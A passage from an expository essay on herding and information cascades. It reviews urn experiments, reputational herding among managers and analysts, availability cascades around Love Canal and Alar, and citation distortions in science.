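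Seeing each other's guesses probably helped because people make different mistakes when they weigh up a long record. Something similar could happen among experts who have all read the same studies, so a colleague's opinion could be useful even if that colleague knows nothing new. Groups that saw each other's guesses also agreed more, but an outsider would be wrong to treat the extra agreement as extra evidence about the urn.

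Agranov and colleagues also tested groups whose members saw only their own balls and each other's guesses. These groups did better than people working alone but worse than groups that shared every ball. Groups of eight had an advantage over groups of four when everyone saw every ball, but they learned no faster when members saw only their own balls and the guesses. This fits the theoretical limit on how quickly groups learn from actions, although that limit concerns the long run and the games lasted only 20 rounds.

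### From urns to expert opinion

Most of these participants were students, and professionals may behave differently. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, compared students with market professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade in a cascade experiment. The professionals were better at judging the quality of the public evidence, and their decisions did not depend on whether the task involved gains or losses. The result is encouraging, but traders infer what others know from their actions as part of their job, and many scientific experts get little practice at this.

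Experts tend to give advice, whereas participants in urn experiments usually see only their predecessors' choices. In an experiment by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, participants followed a predecessor's advice more readily than they copied the predecessor's action, even though the two should have been equally informative. Urn results may therefore understate how readily people follow a stated opinion.

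A more serious objection is that experimenters tell participants the signal precision, while nobody can tell a doctor or a scientist how reliable their evidence is. If everyone's evidence is equally good, though, people need to know the precision only to decide how confident to be. They can decide when to follow without it, because two signals outweigh one contrary signal whatever the precision is.

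Participants in an urn experiment also know that everyone draws from the same urn, whereas experts have to judge whether their own evidence is better or worse than other people's. One part of March and Ziegelmeyer's study comes close to this difficulty. Some participants watched guesses by computers that they knew to be perfectly rational, while others watched guesses by people. The share who relied too much on their own signals rose from 16 percent with computers to 49 percent with people, and the share who conformed too much fell from 44 to 34 percent. Doubt about the quality of other people's choices made participants more independent, often to their disadvantage. Experts who are unsure how well informed their colleagues are may react in the same way.

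The objection is strongest against applying laboratory cascade rates to real groups. In Goeree and his co-authors' sequences of 20 people, the first cascade lasted to the end in 4 percent of cases when precision was 5/9 and in 13 percent when it was 2/3. In one extra session with precision at 3/4, it did so in 28 of 30 sequences. A modest difference in the quality of evidence can therefore change whether cascades almost always break or almost always last, and no one could measure that difference on a real expert panel.

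## Experts who protect their reputations

Participants in the urn experiments earned money for naming the right urn, and nobody judged their ability. Experts usually depend on what employers and colleagues think of their judgment, which can lead them to agree with an earlier opinion that doesn't persuade them. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed how managers with this concern may copy each other's investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own.

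### Why the second expert copies the first

Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has one private signal about whether investment will pay. Each manager is either able or weak, but nobody, including the managers, knows which. The second manager sees the first one's choice but not the signal behind it. Once both have chosen, everyone learns whether investment paid, and employers estimate the probability that each manager is able. The managers care only about that estimate.

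An able manager's signal is informative but sometimes wrong, while a weak manager's signal is noise. Able managers also tend to make the same mistakes because, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding*, they "observe a piece of the same truth". In the simplest version of the model, two able managers always get the same signal, so if two managers disagree, at least one of them is weak.

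Suppose half of all managers are able and half are weak, and an investment is equally likely to pay off or fail. Able managers' signals are right 80 percent of the time and weak managers' signals 50 percent, so the signal of a manager of unknown ability is right 65 percent of the time.

The first manager does best by following the signal. If employers assume that the choice reflects the signal, they will put the chance that this manager is able at 62 percent after a correct choice and 29 percent after a wrong one. Their estimate will average 50 percent if the manager follows the signal and 40 percent if the manager goes against it.

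Now suppose the first manager declines to invest, but the second has a signal in favor. The signals cancel, so the second manager thinks investment is as likely to pay as not. If employers take both choices at face value, they will estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows:

| Second manager's choice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
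| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

Agreeing gives an average of about 56 percent, and disagreeing gives 33 percent. The biggest difference is in the last column. A manager who is wrong along with others may still be an able one, since able managers make the same mistakes, but a manager who is wrong alone is probably weak. Economists call this "sharing the blame."

Employers can work this out, so they learn nothing when the second manager agrees, and their estimate stays at 50 percent, which is still better than the 33 percent a dissenter can expect. Every later manager is in the same position, so if a hundred managers decline to invest, their choices reflect only one signal. The odds that they are right are about 1.9 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 for a cascade built on two signals of the same precision.

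The theory more strongly supports the claim that the second manager's choice will hide their signal than the claim that it will match the first manager's. Moreno de Barreda notes that the second manager could just as well do the opposite of the first every time. Copying is the natural outcome if employers would read dissent as an honest report of a contrary signal.

The tendency to herd can exist even when able managers don't make the same mistakes, though shared errors strengthen it. Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding of this kind required shared errors. With independent errors, the second manager in the example would have an expected reputation of 45 percent whether agreeing or disagreeing with the first. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, showed that this tie occurs only because investment starts out exactly as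 likely to pay as not. If the initial chance is 55 percent and the first manager invests, a contrary signal brings the second manager's estimate back to 55 percent, so investing is still more likely to look right. Investing then gives the second manager an expected reputation of 47 percent, against 43 percent for declining.

### How this differs from a cascade

In reputational herding, other people's choices change the reward for each action as well as providing evidence, whereas in a cascade they only provide evidence. For this reason, *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* (Romano, 2009) classes reputational herding as a payoff externality, along with bank runs.

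Managers may therefore make a choice they believe to be wrong. Suppose a project gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $1.2 million if it fails. The first manager has a favorable signal and invests. The second has an unfavorable one, which brings the chance of success back to 50 percent, for an expected loss of $100,000. People investing their own money would decline, but the second manager invests to avoid looking weak. Even a manager whose evidence was much better than employers realized would gain by dissenting only if at least 92 percent sure that the first manager was wrong.

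Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that concern for reputation can also prevent a cascade. If a project will either gain $1.2 million or lose $1 million, people investing their own money would follow the first investor even when their own signal is contrary. A manager whose errors are independent of the first manager's has no reputational reason to follow, and may act on the contrary signal, which reveals it to others.

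Hiding the second manager's choice from employers, or giving that manager a large enough share of the profits, would remove the reason to copy. Neither change would end a cascade, because people in a cascade already want to be right and aren't trying to impress anyone. Hiding the first manager's choice from the second would stop both kinds of copying, so it wouldn't reveal which one had occurred.

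### An expert who speaks alone

Concern for reputation can distort an expert's stated opinion even when there is nobody to copy. With the numbers above, Ottaviani and Sørensen's result implies that a lone expert will report a signal honestly only if the state's initial probability is between 35 and 65 percent.

Suppose everyone thinks a drug is 80 percent likely to work, and an adviser gets a negative signal. The adviser now puts the chance at 68 percent, so a negative report would probably turn out to be wrong. The adviser reports a positive signal instead, because that gives an expected reputation of 51 percent, compared with 39 percent for a negative report. Listeners who understand this motive will ignore the report, so the adviser's evidence is lost even though no other expert spoke earlier.

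Letting people state exact probabilities prevents cascades in the basic model, but it helps much less when experts want to look well informed. Suppose the common estimate of some quantity is 100, and an expert's own equally reliable measurement is 120. The honest forecast is 110, and evaluators who saw it would infer that the expert had measured 120. The expert would rather have them believe the measurement was 110, which is more likely to be close to the outcome, and so announces 105, the honest forecast for that measurement. Once evaluators allow for this shading, the expert has a reason to shade further, and precise reports stop being credible.

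In *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts in such a model can credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength, even if they are free to send any message. Their later paper *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) similarly found that experts who privately know something about their own accuracy can credibly communicate only part of their information.

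But stronger prior information doesn't always make advice less useful. In Vong's model (*Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, 2025), listeners disregard the expert, no matter how well informed, only when the prior information is of middling quality. A laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (*Looking into Crystal Balls*) supports the main prediction about lone experts. Participants reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful.

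### Reasons to stand out

Experts who know they are able have less reason to hide their evidence. Building on work by Brett Trueman, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when experts know their own ability perfectly and their errors are independent, able experts report their signals honestly. If weak experts always went along with the general opinion, every dissenter would look able, so some weak experts dissent as well, although their evidence is worthless.

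When experts have partial knowledge of their own ability, the result depends on how much they know. Suppose some managers in the earlier example, the promising ones, have private reasons to think they are able. If those reasons raise the chance that they are able to only 60 percent, the manager who goes second still always copies the first. Above 67 percent, promising managers who go second report their own signals, and some unpromising ones contradict the first manager to look like them. If able managers' errors were independent, the threshold would be 55 percent. Experienced experts have had more time to learn how good they are, which is one reason to expect them to be bolder.

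Contests reward forecasters more directly for differing from each other. Suppose a hundred forecasters all think there is a 20 percent chance of a recession, and those who predict correctly will share a prize. If the other ninety-nine predict no recession, joining them is worth 0.8 percent of the prize on average, while predicting a recession is worth 20 percent. Forecasters will keep switching until about twenty predict a recession and eighty don't. To an outsider they would seem to disagree, although all hundred have the same evidence and interpret it the same way.

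A forecaster near the bottom of a ranking has a similar motive, because agreeing with the others would preserve the low rank, while a bold forecast might improve it. Unknown forecasters may therefore be timid if one conspicuous mistake would get them fired, or bold if they are likely to lose their job anyway.

### Evidence from security analysts

Security analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors to buy or sell shares. Their opinions are public and dated, and the results soon follow, so researchers can compare each opinion with earlier ones and with what actually happened.

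In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) examined how analysts' forecasts affected their careers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts that were far from the consensus, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early and revised their forecasts more often.

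The dismissals are better evidence of concern for reputation than beginners' caution is, because they show that beginners had something to lose by standing apart. Caution alone would not show such concern, since people with weaker evidence should rely more on others anyway. In research led by Clement, analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer. Bold forecasts were also more accurate, which fits the idea that analysts stand apart when they have good evidence.

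Buy and sell recommendations show more direct signs of influence. In *Herding among security analysts*, Welch (2000) found that each recommendation influenced the next two analysts, and traced this to short-lived information in the latest revisions. Analysts who followed those revisions were therefore at least partly learning from them. The consensus also influenced analysts, but no more strongly when it correctly predicted share prices than when it didn't. Welch took this as a sign of herding on little information. This pattern fits both a cascade and reputational herding, because the recommendations don't reveal what analysts privately believed.

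Investors seem to allow for the herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was further from the consensus. As in the urn experiments, a dissenting opinion carried more information than one that joined the majority.

### When shared news looks like herding

Analysts may revise their forecasts together because they are reacting to the same news, like investors who all sell when interest rates rise. Similar forecasts therefore don't show that analysts are copying each other.

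Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that doesn't rely on clustering. An honest forecast is in the middle of what the analyst thinks likely, so it should be too high about half the time and too low the other half, wherever the consensus is. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst's honest estimate is $1.10. An analyst who herds might announce $1.05, and actual earnings would exceed that forecast more than half the time. One who exaggerates might announce $1.15, and earnings would fall short more than half the time.

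The researchers therefore look at how often forecasts overshoot the actual result in the direction away from the consensus. A rate below one half indicates herding, and a rate above it indicates exaggeration. Shared news moves the forecasts together but doesn't make honest ones more likely to overshoot than undershoot.

When a surprise affects a whole industry, the test also has to average the results for forecasts above and below the consensus. Suppose an unexpected boom makes 70 percent of honest forecasts too low. Only 30 percent of the forecasts above the consensus are too high, which looks like herding, but 70 percent of those below it are too low, which looks like exaggeration. The average is 50 percent, the correct figure for honest forecasts.

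With this test, Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus, making forecasts that are further from it than their own evidence justifies. The forecasts can still be close together because analysts draw on shared news.

Studies of forecasts outside the stock market have also found exaggeration. *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) found it in most industrial economies, but found herding in a set of emerging ones. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied Bernhardt and colleagues' test to forecasts of housing starts and also found exaggeration. In Canada and the United States, these forecasts were less accurate when forecasters exaggerated more.

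Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows that typical tests can indicate herding when forecasters disagree for other reasons. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for herding in earnings forecasts in a different way, using mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of analysts. In the underlying model, as the number of forecasters rises, forecasts spread out less if each forecaster wants to be near the others and more if each wants to be different. The mergers gave strong evidence that analysts want their forecasts to be near each other's.

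These findings may be compatible if analysts are somewhat drawn towards their colleagues' views but have a stronger tendency to overrate their own evidence. However, *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information* attributes the overweighting mainly to incentives. It found that analysts gave their own evidence too much weight on average, especially when they were more optimistic than the consensus. When they were more pessimistic, they overweighted it less and sometimes gave it too little weight. An analyst can thus exaggerate good news and play down bad news, and a single overall rate of herding may not show these opposite habits.

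The form of the opinion probably also matters. An analyst can differ from others by a cent in an earnings forecast, but has little room to differ slightly in a recommendation to buy or sell. Evidence that forecasters exaggerate small numerical differences is therefore weak evidence that experts will openly disagree with a majority on a yes-or-no question.

Analysts also learn within months whether they were right, while experts who judge distant or unlikely dangers may never find out. If the employers in the earlier example never learned whether the investment paid off, they could judge the second manager only by comparison with the first, so they would treat agreement as a sign of competence. Taking both choices at face value, they would put the chance that the second manager is able at 60 percent after agreement and 33 percent after disagreement. If able managers' errors were independent,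 the figures would still differ, at 54 and 45 percent, but knowing the outcome would then make the second manager's expected reputation the same whether the two agreed or disagreed.

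## Public fears and private doubts about risks

Concern for reputation also affects what people say about public dangers such as toxic waste or contaminated food. Few people can test a water supply themselves, so they judge its safety largely from what others say, some of whom may be hiding their doubts. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, used this reliance on others and the concern for reputation to explain how a whole society can come to fear one risk and ignore another.

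### How a fear spreads

The theory of availability cascades starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A striking event gets people talking about a danger, which makes it easier to recall. The danger then seems more likely, so more people talk about it. Anyone who publicly doubts it may look callous or ignorant, so some doubters fall silent and others join in. The remaining doubters then hear almost nobody who agrees with them, and may stop trusting their own judgment.

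Public statements about a risk give people evidence but can also pressure them to agree, which makes their own statements less reliable as evidence. Suppose a dump is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and three neighbors each have independent evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. The first has evidence of danger and says so. The second has evidence of safety, which leaves the odds even, but expresses alarm to avoid seeming heartless. The third also has evidence of safety, but believes both statements and concludes that the dump is 60 percent likely to be dangerous. Based on the evidence all three actually have, the probability is only 40 percent.

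Unlike the doctors in the basic model, people in an availability cascade can grow more convinced without hearing from anyone new. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which people found a statement more believable simply because they had heard it before.

Like other kinds of agreement, a sudden, widespread fear may only mean that many people reacted to the same event. It is an availability cascade if some people's alarm frightens others, whose alarm frightens still more.

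Some activists, companies, journalists and officials try to start such a process on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs". They choose a vivid case, compare it to a disaster everyone remembers, pass selected facts to reporters, and make agreement seem virtuous and doubt shameful. Business groups that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicize the most extravagant damages awards. American suicide hotlines encouraged stories about suicides at Christmas, when donations are easier to raise, although the suicide rate is no higher then. Most campaigners probably believe what they say, since they too hear mainly from people who agree with them.

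### Thresholds for speaking out

Preference falsification is the public expression of a view that differs from one's private view. Kuran developed the concept in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran and Sunstein see signs of it after the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, when officials seem not to have believed terrorists were responsible but treated the idea as serious in public because denying it would have seemed callous. The government soon adopted airport security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year.

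Hidden doubts can come out suddenly. Suppose a hundred residents all privately doubt that a nearby dump is dangerous, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one resident at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Two people have now spoken, so the person with threshold 2 joins them, and eventually all hundred speak out.

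If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other thresholds stayed the same, the first person would speak and the other ninety-nine would stay silent, because nobody would be willing to speak second. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published this example in 1978, though his version was about people deciding whether to join a riot.

An outsider could hardly tell the two groups apart in advance. An anonymous poll would show a hundred doubters in each, and the average threshold is 49.50 in one group and 49.51 in the other. The residents couldn't foresee the outcome either. They know at most their own thresholds, and before anyone speaks, each sees ninety-nine neighbors who seem to accept that the dump is dangerous.

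Small accidents can matter as much as small differences. If a visitor to the second group also voiced doubts, two people would have spoken, and everyone else would follow. If each of the hundred residents had a random threshold from 0 to 99, with every number equally likely, nobody would speak in 37 percent of groups and only one person would in another 14 percent. All hundred would speak in fewer than 3 percent. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 came as a surprise.

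The example treats all speakers as equal. In practice, as Kuran and Sunstein point out, a senior official's opinion creates more pressure than a clerk's, so who speaks first can matter a great deal.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,800 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with soil and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses went up there. After unusually heavy rain in the mid-1970s, some of the waste came to the surface.

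In 1978 local newspapers reported residents' fears about the Love Canal waste site, and Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, began going door to door to organize protests. That August the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril", and the governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Gibbs's group once took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to stay in the news. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The same month, residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress created the Superfund program to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had set aside $13.6 billion for the program.

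Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved that the contamination at Love Canal, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They were right to distrust the chromosome study, which had no control group. A better study found no more chromosome damage in Love Canal residents than in people from another neighborhood.

But there is good evidence that the contamination occurred. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports that investigators took more than 800 air samples from 400 houses and found the highest levels of two of the chemicals in the homes nearest the dump. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in blood samples residents gave while they still lived there, people who had lived closest to the canal had higher levels of two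 chemicals than those farther away.

The New York State Department of Health traced about 6,000 former residents through 1996. The table combines the mortality results with the cancer incidence results from *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009). A ratio of 1 means the rate was the same as in the rest of New York State outside New York City.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
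|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attacks | 1.39 | 1.16 to 1.66 |
| Deaths from injury and poisoning | 1.41 | 1.08 to 1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91 to 2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76 to 2.58 |

These results don't support the image of a neighborhood full of dying people. Heart attack deaths were no more common than in the surrounding county, which suggests a regional difference. The cancer excesses are small in absolute terms, with 23 cases of bladder cancer where about 16 would be expected, and could be due to chance. The birth results are harder to dismiss, because Austin and colleagues found a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born at Love Canal before the relocation. They also found more birth defects than expected among boys born from 1983 to 1996, although this could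 be due to chance.

Many residents rejected the state's research. *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* (Scott, 2008) reports that Gibbs called the research a "final whitewash" and that another former resident thought it left too many people out. The Sun Journal (2004) reports complaints that the researchers relied on existing registries of cancers, deaths and birth defects instead of examining people. The health department conceded that even an unusual pattern of illness could not necessarily be linked to the chemicals.

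Some of these objections have merit. Gensburg and colleagues estimate that they included about 95 percent of residents from the 1970s but only 60 percent of those from the 1960s. They counted no cancers from before 1979, and half of the people they followed were still under 50 in 1996. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, adds that nobody measured exposure before 1978, so the researchers may have misjudged who was exposed and missed real effects. The relocation also ended most of the exposure, so the results cannot show what would have happened if the families had stayed.

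Skeptics thought the same research vindicated them. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* concluded that residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. It also cited a scientific panel's finding that a 1979 survey of residents' illnesses was "literally impossible to interpret". That criticism is fair, but the magazine's conclusion is too reassuring given the premature births.

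Whether people exaggerated the danger is a separate question from whether their alarm was a cascade. Neighbors clearly frightened each other in meetings and conversation, but many also had evidence of their own, since people had reported chemical odors, fires and small explosions at the site before 1976. Kuran and Sunstein say that the fears of one resident who wept on television came entirely from acquaintances and the media. Yet by their own account, the chromosome study had found abnormalities in that resident, which was personal evidence, though unreliable. They also say that officials and others plainly hid their real views, but their account of Love Canal includes no anonymous polls or private records to show who was pretending.

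### Alar

Apple growers used Alar to keep fruit on the tree longer and make it look better. About one percent of Alar is UDMH, a chemical that can cause cancer. In early 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a safety study in rats and mice. Moderate doses of Alar had not affected the number of tumors, but large doses of UDMH had increased it.

From these results the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television program *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned to repeat its message in so many places that ordinary shoppers could not avoid it. Stores and schools got rid of apples, and one caller asked officials whether it was safe to pour apple juice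 down the drain. Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year.

The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the original figure. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people at all. Growers sued *60 Minutes* and the environmental group, but a judge dismissed the case against the broadcaster because they could not prove its statements false. Kuran and Sunstein mention only in a footnote that two defenders of the alarm, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, argued in 1998 that it had rested on "solid science".

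The alarm can be defended even on the agency's later estimate of one in 250,000, which would mean about 80 to 100 cancers among the same number of children. That is a lot to accept for better-looking apples. Kuran and Sunstein agree that the risk was not trivial, but they reply that more expensive apples could lead children to eat less fruit, and that growers switched to substitutes that might turn out to be worse. Settling the matter would require knowing how much less fruit children ate and how much harm the substitutes did.

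Alar is weaker evidence of a cascade than Love Canal. Millions of people got the same frightening estimate from one broadcast and the coverage that followed. A parent who believed that one child in 4,200 would get cancer had good reason to stop buying apples, whatever other parents did. The group's campaign of repetition fits the theory, but we cannot tell from sales figures alone how much of the fear came from the estimate and how much from other people's reactions to it.

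### Alarm, neglect and hidden beliefs

Kuran and Sunstein chose the Love Canal, Alar and Flight 800 scares, all of which they consider exaggerated, because they illustrate the theory well. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often availability cascades exaggerate risks and how often they draw attention to real ones. To find out, researchers would have to collect risk claims before anyone knew which were right, and record how each one spread and whether it proved correct.

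The mechanism does not favor alarm over calm. Kuran and Sunstein point out that if people treat anyone who warns of global warming as a fanatic, those who are worried may keep quiet, and their silence makes the danger seem smaller to everyone else. They also imagine a worried person who pretends to be calm because an influential newspaper columnist has dismissed the danger. Campaigners can do a great deal of good by breaking such a silence. When complaining about second-hand smoke seemed prissy, for example, no one person could change that perception.

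Whether people overestimate or underestimate a risk probably depends on who bears the consequences of the error. News organizations gain more from reporting dangers than from reporting safety, and an official who wrongly reassures parents has more to fear than one who worries them needlessly. But people tend to resist warnings when heeding them would require an obvious sacrifice, such as giving up driving. Reactions to the same hazard also vary by country. Nuclear power was widely accepted in France but feared in the United States, and *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) attributes such national differences partly to availability and cascades.

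A rush of public statements can reveal what people already believed. Suppose a hundred engineers privately think their plant is unsafe, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. Once the first engineer speaks, the rest follow one by one. Their colleagues' example affects when they speak but not what they believe, so this is not an information cascade, though it looks like one. If the engineers reached their views independently, their agreement is overwhelming evidence that the plant is unsafe.

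An outsider who sees only the statements of engineers or AI researchers cannot tell which of these happened. Memos, private letters or anonymous surveys from before the first statement could help. The last people to speak are the hardest to interpret. Someone who waits for ninety-nine others may have been very afraid to speak up, or may disagree and have finally given in.

### When one side is more rewarding to voice

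People may also enjoy voicing a particular view or win approval for it, regardless of how many others have already voiced it. Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026), in *Moral Inversion*, calculate how this affects the reliability of a consensus. In their model, people speak in turn and receive a payoff of 1 for endorsing the true state. They also receive an expressive payoff, v, for endorsing one particular state, whether or not it is true. Everyone knows the size of v and takes it into account.

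The paper is about how the public comes to blame the wrong party for a harm, but the mathematics also applies to a dump that may be dangerous or safe. Suppose calling it dangerous earns the extra payoff. People then call it safe only if they think the chance that it is safe is at least

(1 + v) / 2

When v is 1/4, this is 62.5 percent. The payoff makes people more willing to call the dump dangerous, but it also makes each such statement weaker evidence, because listeners know the speaker had another reason to make it.

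In one example, the two states start out equally likely and nobody's own evidence can more than triple the odds. People end up agreeing that a safe dump is dangerous 25 percent of the time without the payoff for calling it dangerous, and 50 percent of the time with v at 1/4. The reliability of a consensus that the dump is dangerous falls from 75 to 64 percent, while that of a consensus that it is safe rises from 75 to 83 percent. The "safe" consensus becomes more reliable because people reach it despite the reward for saying the opposite. If reassurance earned the payoff instead, the effects would be reversed.

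Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a larger payoff always has these effects on the favored consensus if strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence. Otherwise, a larger payoff can help. In their counterexample, each person gets a test result that is either 75 or 90 percent accurate, and the 90 percent results are more common. With v at 3/7, everyone follows a first speaker who says "dangerous". With v at 7/13, a first speaker would say "dangerous" even after a moderately reassuring test, so the next person learns less from the statement and still uses their own evidence.

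The improvement is slight. The chance of a consensus that a safe dump is dangerous falls from 16.3 to 15.6 percent, and the reliability of a consensus on danger rises from 85.7 to 86.3 percent. A still larger payoff does harm again. With v at 3/4, the chance that people agree a safe dump is dangerous is more than a third.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that real listeners may suspect others of exaggerating and still not discount what they hear by enough. In the first example, an outsider who didn't know about the payoff would think a consensus on danger was 75 percent reliable when it was really 64 percent reliable. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls to policymakers, which would remove the reward for voicing one side. But the polls would still record beliefs that people had formed by taking other people's exaggerations at face value.

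## Citation and premature consensus in science

Scientists publish their reasons along with their conclusions, so a reader who doubts a claim can follow its references back to the data. People in the basic cascade model can't do this, because they see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. Scientists should therefore be harder to mislead, provided they follow the references.

In a citation cascade, a claim's apparent support grows through papers that cite earlier papers without adding evidence. One experiment can turn into twenty supporting papers like this:

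1 experiment → 4 papers that cite it → 1 review that cites those 4 → 15 papers that cite the review

Suppose the claim starts at even odds and the experiment raises them to 4 to 1. The odds are still 4 to 1 after all twenty papers, because the papers rely on the same experiment. A reader who mistook them for twenty separate experiments of the same quality would put the odds at about a trillion to 1. This isn't quite an information cascade, because most of the twenty authors have no experiment of their own to set aside. But an outsider who counts each paper as independent evidence makes the same mistake as one who counts the doctors adopting a drug.

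### Beta amyloid in muscle

The best-known study of such a case is *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), by the neurologist Steven Greenberg. Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many specialists came to believe that it also builds up in, and injures, the muscle fibers of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg collected the 242 papers in the PubMed index that addressed this belief up to October 2007. They contained 675 citations supporting what they said about it.

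Greenberg identified the ten papers with the most authority, using a method like the one search engines use to rank web pages. All ten supported the claim, but only four had data that tested it, and those four came from the same laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined tissue samples from 35 patients between them. Such samples typically contain thousands of fibers, but the laboratories found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven. Two more of the six papers came from the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers, and reported that the same molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases.

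These ten papers received 214 citations, of which 94 percent went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Authors left out the critical results even though nobody had refuted them. The laboratory that had produced some of those results never cited one of its own contrary papers.

Greenberg found several other distortions:

- **Amplification.** Most of the growth in support came from papers with no data on the question. Of all the chains of citations in the network, 95 percent ran through four reviews by one research group.
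- **Diversion.** One study found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited it as support for the claim.
- **Dead ends.** Twenty-seven papers stated that beta amyloid builds up before other damage appears. Of their 37 supporting citations, nine led to papers that didn't mention the timing at all.
- **Hypotheses turned into facts.** An early paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later one cited it for the flat statement that they come first.

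The question of timing was later reopened. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) put inflammation before degeneration in the subtitle of *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*.

The growth in citation chains that Greenberg reports is less alarming than it sounds, because chains multiply very quickly in any literature. Supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while chains of supportive citations increased 777-fold, to 220,553. If twenty papers each cite one experiment and every earlier paper in the group, they create more than a million chains leading back to the experiment, whether it was good or bad. The share of citations that went to critical data is much better evidence of a problem.

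Greenberg suggests that the belief may be an information cascade, and that many authors may never have heard of the critical data. That is plausible for outsiders to the specialty, but it can't explain why a laboratory would ignore its own results. Greenberg also describes rewards for repeating the claim, since a strong hypothesis based on current literature helps to win grants. Eight of the nine funded grant proposals in the study contained biased citations or invented facts. The study covers one belief, chosen for its importance to patients, so it can't show how common such networks are. It also doesn't test whether the belief is true.

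### Why readers don't check

Many of these distortions would come to light quickly if scientists read everything they cited, but Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, review evidence that they often don't. One team used the spread of misprints in physics papers to estimate that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of citations from other papers' reference lists. Another examined 3,347 citations in leading psychology journals and found that about 19 percent left out crucial details or misrepresented the source.

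Chen and colleagues' main example is a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than a fifth of them mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Doctors prescribing opioids to people at home could therefore find hundreds of references for a reassuring claim that the original data did not support.

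Chen and colleagues also measured the distortion on a large scale. They used a language model to score how closely a citing sentence matched the nearest claim in the cited paper, from 1 for completely different to 5 for identical. They compared pairs of papers that cited the same claim, where one paper cited only the original and the other also cited an intermediate paper that had discussed it. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower, and they tended to score lower still if the intermediary was inaccurate.

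A difference of 0.06 is tiny, and the score doesn't distinguish a harmless paraphrase from an error. A difference that small wouldn't turn a hypothesis into a fact on its own, but it fits the theory that small losses add up as a message passes from person to person over many steps.

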